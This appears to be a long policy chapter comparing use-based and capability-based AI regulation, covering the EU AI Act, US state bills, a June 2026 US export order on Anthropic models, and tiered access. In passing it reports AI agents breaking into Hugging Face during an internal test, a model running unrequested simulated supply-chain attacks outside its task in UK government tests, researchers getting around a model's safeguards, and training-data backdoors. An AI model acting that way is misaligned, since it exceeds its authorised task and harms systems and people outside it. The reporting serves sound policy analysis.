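The laws in California, New York and Illinois bind companies that train advanced models. An employer who uses someone else's software to screen job applicants has no duties under them. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also places duties on that employer, starting in December 2027. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, based on what people use them for, and another for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, based on how capable they are.

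### Banned uses and high-risk uses

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The original Act banned eight practices. An amendment in July 2026 added two more, both concerning sexual images, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

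Other uses are legal but "high-risk", and a system can fall into this category in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if EU law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers AI intended for any use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

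Within each area, the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) names particular uses. Under biometrics, it includes systems that identify people remotely but excludes those meant only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. So a camera that picks faces out of a crowd is high-risk, but a face scanner that only confirms an employee's identity at the office door is not.

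The company that puts a high-risk system on the market is its "provider". It must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. A business that uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties, such as having competent staff supervise it. The Act imposes few or no duties for most other AI systems.

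These rules depend on the system's intended use, regardless of the underlying model's capability. A small model trained on a few thousand old job applications falls under the same rules as the world's most advanced model if both are used to help choose whom to hire.

### One tool for screening job applications

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs, predicts how well each applicant would do the job and ranks them. Article 5 does not ban this, but the employment entry in Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The program is therefore high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3).

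That exemption is for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A system must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews the change.
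- It only prepares the ground for an assessment.

The ranking program fails, since it influences who gets an interview. It would fail even if it met one of the conditions, because the exemption is never open to a system that profiles people, and predicting someone's performance at work is profiling. Small changes to the product lead to different results:

| Version of the program | Likely result |
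|---|---|
| Ranks applicants by predicted performance | High-risk |
| Finds duplicate applications | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |
| Infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Banned |
| General chatbot that an employer decides to use for ranking CVs | High-risk, and the employer may take on the provider's duties |

The last version shows a weakness of rules about use. A twelve-person firm that pastes CVs into a chatbot may become responsible for risk management and technical records on a system it did not build and cannot inspect. The firm probably won't know it has these duties, and regulators are unlikely to notice.

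Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, so they have an obvious temptation to claim it when they shouldn't. But they must write down their reasoning before selling the system and enter it in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The July 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept these duties. Officials who suspect that companies are abusing the exemption can therefore start with these records. The Commission also published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems around the same time, according to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

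### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The amendment also gave the ranking program's provider more time to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

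A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is also exempt until its design changes significantly, and this concession will last longer than the delay. One sale is enough to exempt the whole product line. If the provider licenses the ranking program to a single employer in November 2027, it can still sell the same version to thousands of others in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but programs sold only to private employers have no such deadline. An old program can discriminate just as badly as a new one, so whether the duties apply depends partly on a market entry date that is unrelated to the hazard.

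In another respect, the amendment tied the Act's rules more closely to hazards. It clarified that a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only shortens the wait for a lift is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

### How closely the use categories follow risk

The Act's stated principle is that higher risks call for stricter rules. But the legislature decided in advance which kinds of use are high-risk, so a system is classified without anyone first measuring the probability or severity of the harm it might cause, and the results are sometimes odd.

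Under the EU AI Act, a program that a bakery uses to sort forty applications for a weekend job is high-risk, while a wellness app that gives two million people advice about their symptoms may not be, if it falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The Act does not cover military AI, and self-driving cars and drones are mostly subject to other laws. The Act requires a risk management process only for systems already in the high-risk category, so the provider of a dangerous but unlisted system does not have to look for its dangers.

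The evidence behind the list was thin. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultation. The Parliament and the member states then added entries with little explanation. The Act also gives little weight to benefits. The Commission must consider them when it adds a use to the list, but a program that finds good applicants whom human recruiters overlook is subject to the same requirements as one that doesn't.

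These criticisms of the list are fair, but if each system's risk were assessed separately, the provider would usually make the assessment, and it has a reason to find the risk low. With a list, an employer can look up whether recruitment is included, just as a warehouse manager can look up whether chlorine is on OSHA's list. The Commission can also add or remove uses without a new law, which would have been useful in the case of ammonium nitrate.

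The hazard here also depends more on use than it does for cyberattacks. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that programs for hiring, lending and choosing tenants all help someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raise the same concerns about fairness and explanation, and a legislature can write one set of rules for all of them. The harm comes from the decision, and a crude program can do as much harm as an advanced one. Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that used little more than averages of people's yearly income, wrongly assessed large numbers of welfare recipients as owing money.

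### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

A list of uses works badly for a model that has many possible uses, so the Act has a separate test for general-purpose models, based on whether they pose "systemic risk". A systemic risk arises from a model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant effect on the EU market or on society, and can spread widely through the products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

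The definition therefore names capability. In practice a number does most of the work. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. From there the process has several steps:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
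2. It may argue that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computing power that went into it.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the provider has the extra duties.
4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data and test results, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

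The Act's design is better than a bare compute threshold because a provider can contest the classification of a harmless model, and the Commission can still cover a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. The state laws allow neither. The second correction is harder to use, because someone must first notice that a model below the threshold is dangerous, whereas a provider above it knows that it is covered and has every reason to gather evidence.

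If a start-up trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^24 operations and it turns out to be as capable as the market leaders, the model has high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition, whatever its training compute. But the Act sets no test score for high-impact capabilities, so the start-up can easily conclude that it is outside the rules, in which case it will remain outside them until the Commission learns otherwise. A model that only designs viruses isn't general-purpose, so the systemic-risk test does not apply to it, and Annex III does not list biological design as a high-risk use.

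Like SB 53's references to the frontier, the definition compares a model with its most advanced competitors, not with what an attacker needs. As in California, dangerous capabilities affect developers' duties more than they affect which models are covered. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which has them assess risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks.

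The Commission can amend the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks. This matters because politics as well as evidence influenced the choice of 10^25. During the negotiations, France and Germany pressed for rules that would spare their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

### The argument for regulating use alone

Some critics think lawmakers should drop rules about models and keep only rules about use. Jeremy Howard, chief executive of the AI research company Answer.AI, made this case to California's legislators while they were debating SB 1047. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compared a model with a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that if the law held makers responsible for misuse, only companies with large legal departments could afford to make such tools. He wanted the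 state to regulate AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

Two months later, a longer essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), made the proposal more precise. It distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, from deploying it, which means running it as part of a working system. Howard would regulate only deployment, because weights are a list of numbers that do nothing until someone runs them. Open-weight developers would be free to publish, but the rule would cover a company that runs a model internally, since Howard sees no safety reason to treat internal and external deployment differently. It could therefore have applied to OpenAI's agents, which were running in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face.

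Howard's best evidence that developers keep little control after release comes from Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its answers originally described Taiwan as having always been part of China. After another team retrained it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, its answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for the altered model, because the retraining fell far below the bill's 25 percent limit. Howard thinks this is unfair, and it is hard to disagree in a case like this.

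The same fact weakens Howard's argument when the hazard is severe. If a few hours of retraining can reverse a model's behaviour, they can also remove its refusal to help with an attack. The person who then runs the model is a deployer under Howard's rule, but a criminal would not file a safety plan. Victims would have to rely on ordinary criminal law, which applies only after the harm and only if the police can find someone to charge.

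Howard's proposal is also closer to SB 1047 than its slogan suggests, because he would keep a compute threshold and apply it to the combined training compute of all the models in a deployed system. That addresses systems assembled from several medium-sized models but not small specialised ones.

Whether a tool deserves special rules depends on how much damage one user can do with it. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer and that lawmakers do not write special rules for making hammers. But lawmakers do write special rules for explosives precursors, which let one user do far more damage.

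Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Anyscale, compares AI systems with people in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He observes that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people only after they commit one. He criticises the AI Act for concentrating on checks before sale, because no test can anticipate every task or tools that do not exist yet. He would use such tests as a baseline and rely mainly on continuous, independent monitoring of how systems behave in the real world, with heavier duties for systems that have more autonomy and impact.

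Monitoring would catch problems that tests miss, and the Act requires some of it. It works well for frequent, individually small harms, such as biased rejections, because early cases reveal the pattern in time to prevent many more. It works poorly for biological attacks, because the first one may be catastrophic. The comparison with people also fails because a model that is good at hacking can run as thousands of copies at once, whereas a skilled burglar is only one person.

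### HB 1709 and the burden on users

Ball and Ramakrishnan make two objections to use-based rules. The first is that such rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because many more people use AI than build it.

Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. Bills in at least a dozen other states had used the same basic framework. The Texas bill would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as jobs. This sounds much like Annex III, but the bill defined a decision so broadly that it covered many of the small choices leading up to the final one.

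Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might need an impact assessment for posting it, and another if it used a chatbot to draft the job description. The example is slightly inaccurate because the bill exempted small businesses as users, but a large hospital advertising a job could face the same requirements.

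Some invented figures show how the paperwork could multiply. If forty managers at the hospital each use AI at five points in hiring, and each use needs its own ten-hour assessment, the total is

40 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 hours,

or roughly a year's work for one person. If the law accepts one assessment for each of the five kinds of use, the total falls to 50 hours. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect senior managers to take control of all decisions about AI in order to limit their legal exposure, which would discourage the small experiments through which firms usually find out what a new technology is good for.

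The objection applies more to carelessly drafted rules than to use-based rules in general. The AI Act classifies a system by its provider's intended purpose, so using an ordinary chatbot to write a job description probably would not make it high-risk. Article 6(3) also exempts minor tasks. But Annex III expressly includes systems for placing targeted job advertisements, so the first of the two examples is more plausible than it sounds.

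Texas dropped the approach and in June 2025 enacted a different bill, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to private companies mainly through a short list of prohibited purposes. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage violence or self-harm, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone do not prove that intent. An employer whose ranking program unintentionally rejects women twice as often as men would not violate this law, though it might violate federal discrimination law. Texas removed most of the needless paperwork, but also most of an employer's reason to check for unequal results.

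In May 2024, Colorado had already passed a law closer to HB 1709. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, more than two years after it passed. In both Europe and Colorado, legislators agreed on which uses to regulate well before they were ready to make businesses comply.

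### Dangers that users cannot see

Ball and Ramakrishnan's second objection is more serious for a law meant to prevent severe harm. Some dangers enter a model during training, and users have little chance of detecting them. A model might learn to deceive its users, or an attacker might plant text in its training data that makes it malfunction when a certain phrase appears in its input. An employer can check whether a ranking program rejects too many women by counting the rejections, but it has no comparable way to search for a hidden trigger. A duty on users also makes little sense when they are the potential victims, for example of fraud by the model.

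Legislators who regulate by type of use would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of a system that people can use for almost anything. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that, for the more extreme risks, regulating such a model one application at a time is like a losing game of whac-a-mole (testimony on openparliament.ca).

Wang and Barocas also start from the generality of these models but draw the opposite conclusion. Generative models can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, each with its own dangers, and these applications share only technical features such as training compute. They argue that rules built on those features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and Barocas would regulate applications and their effects, use technical proxies sparingly, and look for every point in the chain of events where something other than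 the AI could prevent the harm.

Their argument is convincing about compute and most everyday harms. It is weaker against rules based on dangerous capabilities, which they treat mainly as a measurement problem. Many applications of a model can share a hazard such as helping with a cyberattack, whether the provider sells them as tutors or programming assistants. The developer can reduce that hazard once for all of them.

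At least one proposal for regulating AI by use includes a separate tier for dual-use hazards, meaning capabilities that serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The proposal appears in *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Knowing a system's intended use isn't enough to place it in that tier. A virology assistant for laboratories and a general chatbot might give equally good help with a dangerous experiment, and only testing both would show it. Lawmakers who adopted the tier would have to decide who runs such tests and on which models.

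## The June 2026 export order and access by class of user

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to users' nationality, regardless of what they wanted to do with the models. The hazard was the models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The restriction lasted eighteen days and ended after Anthropic added safeguards on the capability itself, so the case allows an unusually direct comparison between restricting users and restricting capabilities.

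### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release (Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

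At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The term also covers organisations incorporated abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

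That Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government.

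Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 27 June, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was returning to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure; Fable 5 remained unavailable.

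On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

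### What Lutnick wrote and what Anthropic inferred

Reports of the 12 June letter differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both reports can be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

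Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason: researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic inferred this reason from what officials had told it and from a report it believed they were relying on. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, soon gave a similar account in public, adding that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused.

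The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks spoke of a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic spoke of a few minor findings. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all eight reproduced the most serious result in the report. This evidence is relevant, though Anthropic has the most to gain from it.

US officials may have had a third concern. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said it had no ties to China and the anonymous claims lacked verified facts, according to James.

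Each of these reasons would justify a different rule. If the danger was foreign military intelligence, Lutnick could have barred the military and intelligence services of particular countries, which are the users the regulation he cited addresses. If he distrusted one partner, he could have required Anthropic to cut it off. If a safeguard was weak, it needed repair for everyone, because an American criminal could get around it as easily as a foreign one. None of the three reasons requires excluding every foreign national, though an official who is unsure what has gone wrong may prefer a broader restriction.

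Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department assesses models.

### How well nationality matched the danger

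Few of the people the order covered wanted to attack a computer network. The people covered included engineers at foreign hospitals and banks, security teams in allied governments, and foreign employees of American companies. Rozenshtein points out that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

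The order also left access open to people who could have done harm. It did not restrict a US citizen who wanted to steal from a bank's customers, and a foreign spy could have asked an American accomplice to type the questions. Other models with similar abilities stayed on sale. Anthropic's comparison of eight models included Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and a US licence rule can hardly keep that model from the Chinese military. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability and whether he had judged them all by the same standard.

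Some invented users show how differently the licence rule and the later safeguards treat people:

| User | Licence rule of 12 June | Safeguards of 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who repairs software for a hospital in Lyon | Shut out without a licence | Can use Fable 5, but it blocks some harmless requests |
| Anthropic researcher on a US work visa | Shut out without a licence | No restriction by nationality |
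| Criminal with US citizenship | No restriction | Fable 5 blocks requests it recognises as dangerous |
| Foreign spy with an American accomplice | Shuts out the spy but not the accomplice | Fable 5 blocks the same requests from both |

In practice the order shut out everyone, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address may show which country a computer is in, but a French student in Boston and her American flatmate may share one. A payment card shows little more. Many people also reach a model through another company's product. If a US software firm builds Fable 5 into a tool for its 200 employees, Anthropic may not know which employee sent each request. National Law Review (2026) warned companies that the order could extend to such indirect use, including by automated agents that pass requests along.

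Even an accurate check would not have been enough. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 60 million are foreign nationals, and a check correctly identifies 99 percent of them. The number it lets through by mistake is

60 million × 0.01 = 600,000.

A company facing criminal penalties would probably not take that chance. Nationality therefore lacked a proxy's usual advantage of being easy to measure, since an AI company can read a request more easily than it can verify a passport.

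### The safeguards that came with the end of the order

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks certain requests. According to Anthropic, it stops the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier treats requests the same way regardless of the user's location.

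It also makes mistakes. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and the new one interrupts ordinary programming more often. Suppose Fable 5 receives 1 million programming requests a day, 500 of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest would stop 495 dangerous requests and

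999,500 × 0.02 = 19,990

harmless ones, or about 40 for each dangerous one. A safeguard aimed at the hazard can therefore be very over-inclusive too. But its errors cost much less, because a programmer whose request it blocks gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, while the June order took the whole product away.

It is hard to tell how much the classifier contributed to the government's decision. Lutnick cited his officials' evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong,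 the order seems less necessary than its speed implied.

Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, it came back first. Officials could approve a hundred named institutions one by one to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 had far too many users for that, so officials focused on its safeguards instead.

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a failed safeguard justifies action. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a failure by how much it lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Officials could apply this scale to any company's model. By Anthropic's account, the June failure would have scored low on the first measure because other models could do the same. Governments would need someone independent to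 do the scoring.

### The case for nationality rules

The strongest practical argument for the June order is that officials already had the power to issue something like it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology that has both civilian and military uses. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

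The department can issue these letters quickly. It does not have to consult the public first, and Kessler said that it does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments either. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that if officials believe a dangerous capability is reaching foreigners, they can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later, because losing a model for a few weeks is recoverable and the harm from a successful attack on a power grid may not be. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

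Foreign militaries also differ from other users because they have money, skilled staff and a motive, and US courts cannot punish them as they can punish an American hacker. They could also distil a model's abilities into a model of their own. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks may not detect this, because each question can be harmless on its own.

The legal argument is weaker than it first appears. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible, but the Harvard Law Review essay questions whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its parameters. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the original code from it. If the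 possibility of reconstruction does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation probably should not either. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

Speed is a good reason to give officials an emergency power, but the June order was fast because it was issued by letter, which had little to do with restricting access by nationality. Congress could let an official act just as quickly to suspend, for all users, any model whose safeguards fail a specified test. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Until Congress passes such a law, an official who sees an urgent danger has to use existing powers.

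The concern about foreign militaries supports restricting a much narrower group than all foreign nationals. The Commerce Department defined such a group in a November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or certain other listed countries, and applies only above a set amount of computing power. It does not cover a hospital in Lyon, for example. A data centre can find out who owns a corporate customer far more easily than a chatbot provider can check the citizenship of millions of people. However, the rule concerns chips, not models, and according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it too may stretch the department's authority.

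Covering the broader group also did diplomatic harm. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. If Washington wants its allies to rely on American AI, treating them like adversaries works against that goal.

### Project Glasswing and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic had been sorting users differently since April. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes how the company showed a preview of Mythos to a small group of industry partners two months before the June releases. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use the model to find and repair flaws in software. Anthropic restricts Mythos because of its capability, then decides who may use it based on the customer's work, much as the EU's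 rules on explosives precursors grant access based on professional need.

OpenAI ties its restrictions to two levels of cyber capability set out in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version). A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High, a step the company described as a precaution.

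OpenAI reached the next level, Critical, about seven months later. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

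This arrangement burdens the public much less than the June order. Somebody in Lyon can use Astra to write a letter or debug a website, and loses only the functions that could do serious damage. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the scale, ran the evaluation and chose the testers. A company under pressure to release a product might rate it a level too low or give a valuable customer access too easily.

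The government has also chosen the users itself. On 26 June, the day the government approved the annex for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at its request to only a short list of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was not quite the best process.

### Measuring the hazard in simulated networks

Outsiders can check a company's rating by testing the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the results. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs in a fully simulated environment, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its assigned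 task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

Switching off the classifiers let the Institute measure the underlying model, which a thief who stole the parameters could run without the safeguards that users of the public version would face. A regulator needs results like this to decide which models require protection, and results with the classifiers on to decide whether the protection works.

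The percentages measure how often a model both chose to attack and succeeded, so a model that could have attacked but stayed within its task would score zero. The figures therefore set a minimum for what Astra can do in that simulation, though success there may not carry over to a real network. Even so, the Institute gave two models the same kind of test and found that one completed the attack more than four times as often as the other. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked for comparisons like this. If he had published one for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, anyone could have judged whether Fable 5 deserved different treatment.

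### Why defenders need the same capability

A high score still does not determine who should have the model. A security engineer who wants to repair a company's email server has to find its flaws first, and so does an attacker who wants to read the company's email. They may send a model the same request, in which case the classifier either allows both or blocks both. The June shutdown likewise cut off defenders who had been using Mythos 5, and Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber defences of US allies.

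A provider that wants to help only the engineer has to find out who is asking, since the text of a request does not show what the user will do with the answer. A rule that targets a capability therefore ends up sorting users too, at least for capabilities that defenders need. It can sort them by evidence that bears on the danger, such as their job, the systems they are responsible for and how they have behaved, and citizenship is weak evidence of any of these.

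*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* develops this idea into three tiers. Anyone could use the systems in the learning tier, even anonymously. Users of the exploration tier would have to register, with stricter identity checks as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and every use would be recorded. Each system would be assigned a tier for its capability, autonomy, seriousness of field and intended use, and the strictest of the four would apply, so a company could not move a powerful hacking model into the learning tier by calling it a tutor. Public bodies would set the tiers, so the decision would not be left to a company that profits from access. But public control is not enough by itself. Lutnick could change the list of organisations in the annex to his June letter at any time, and they were not promised notice, a hearing or an appeal.

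Tiered access cannot control who uses open-weight models, and a vetted organisation may employ a thief or lose a password. But it can give partners time to find and repair the most dangerous flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, leaving attackers less to exploit.

### What vetting costs the people left out

Large companies can pass a background check more easily than small ones. A bank has a security department, a contract with the AI company and lawyers to fill in the forms. The volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that the bank depends on may have none of these. The same may be true of an independent researcher who has never worked for a known firm, or a town hospital with one computer technician. Semafor reported that, while the June restrictions lasted, many foreign companies and governments did not know when they would get access.

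Users without access still benefit from some of the work done by those who have it. If a vetted company finds a flaw in a widely used web server and the server's makers publish a fix, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including the town hospital. But attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, so an organisation that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before. Vetted companies are also unlikely to examine the appointment system that the hospital's technician wrote himself, though a criminal might search it for flaws.

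Excluding small organisations also affects competition. A security firm with Mythos 5 can inspect its clients' systems more thoroughly than a rival without it, so an AI company that chooses its partners partly determines which firms succeed in other industries. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce this problem, but they would create more work for whoever does the vetting. A national cybersecurity agency could also vouch for hospitals and water companies that have no contract with a large AI developer.

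A provider could avoid some vetting of users by checking the target instead. Before the model looked for flaws in a website, the provider could ask the user to prove control of it, for example by placing a particular file on the server. The hospital's technician could do this in minutes, wherever he was born, but an outsider could not unless he had already broken in. This check works for a system that only one organisation runs, but not for software that anyone can install, because an attacker can set up his own copy, prove that he controls it and use the flaws the model finds against everyone else who runs it.

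## Bans on AI tools for making sexual abuse images

Nobody has a good reason to own an AI tool for making sexual images of children, so the United Kingdom has criminalised such tools for everyone, whatever the size of the developer or the nationality of the user. The European Union has added a related ban to the AI Act. A rule about models that can find software flaws, by contrast, has to settle who may use them, because hospitals and banks need that capability. The United Kingdom and the European Union still had to decide how to treat general image models, which may be able to make sexual images of children although nobody built them for that purpose.

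The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual abuse images and gets them taken offline, removed 426 pieces of AI-made abuse material between January and October 2025, according to DIGIT. That was about twice as many as a year earlier. The figure covers only what the charity found, so it is little help in estimating how many images people make and keep to themselves.

### The UK offence

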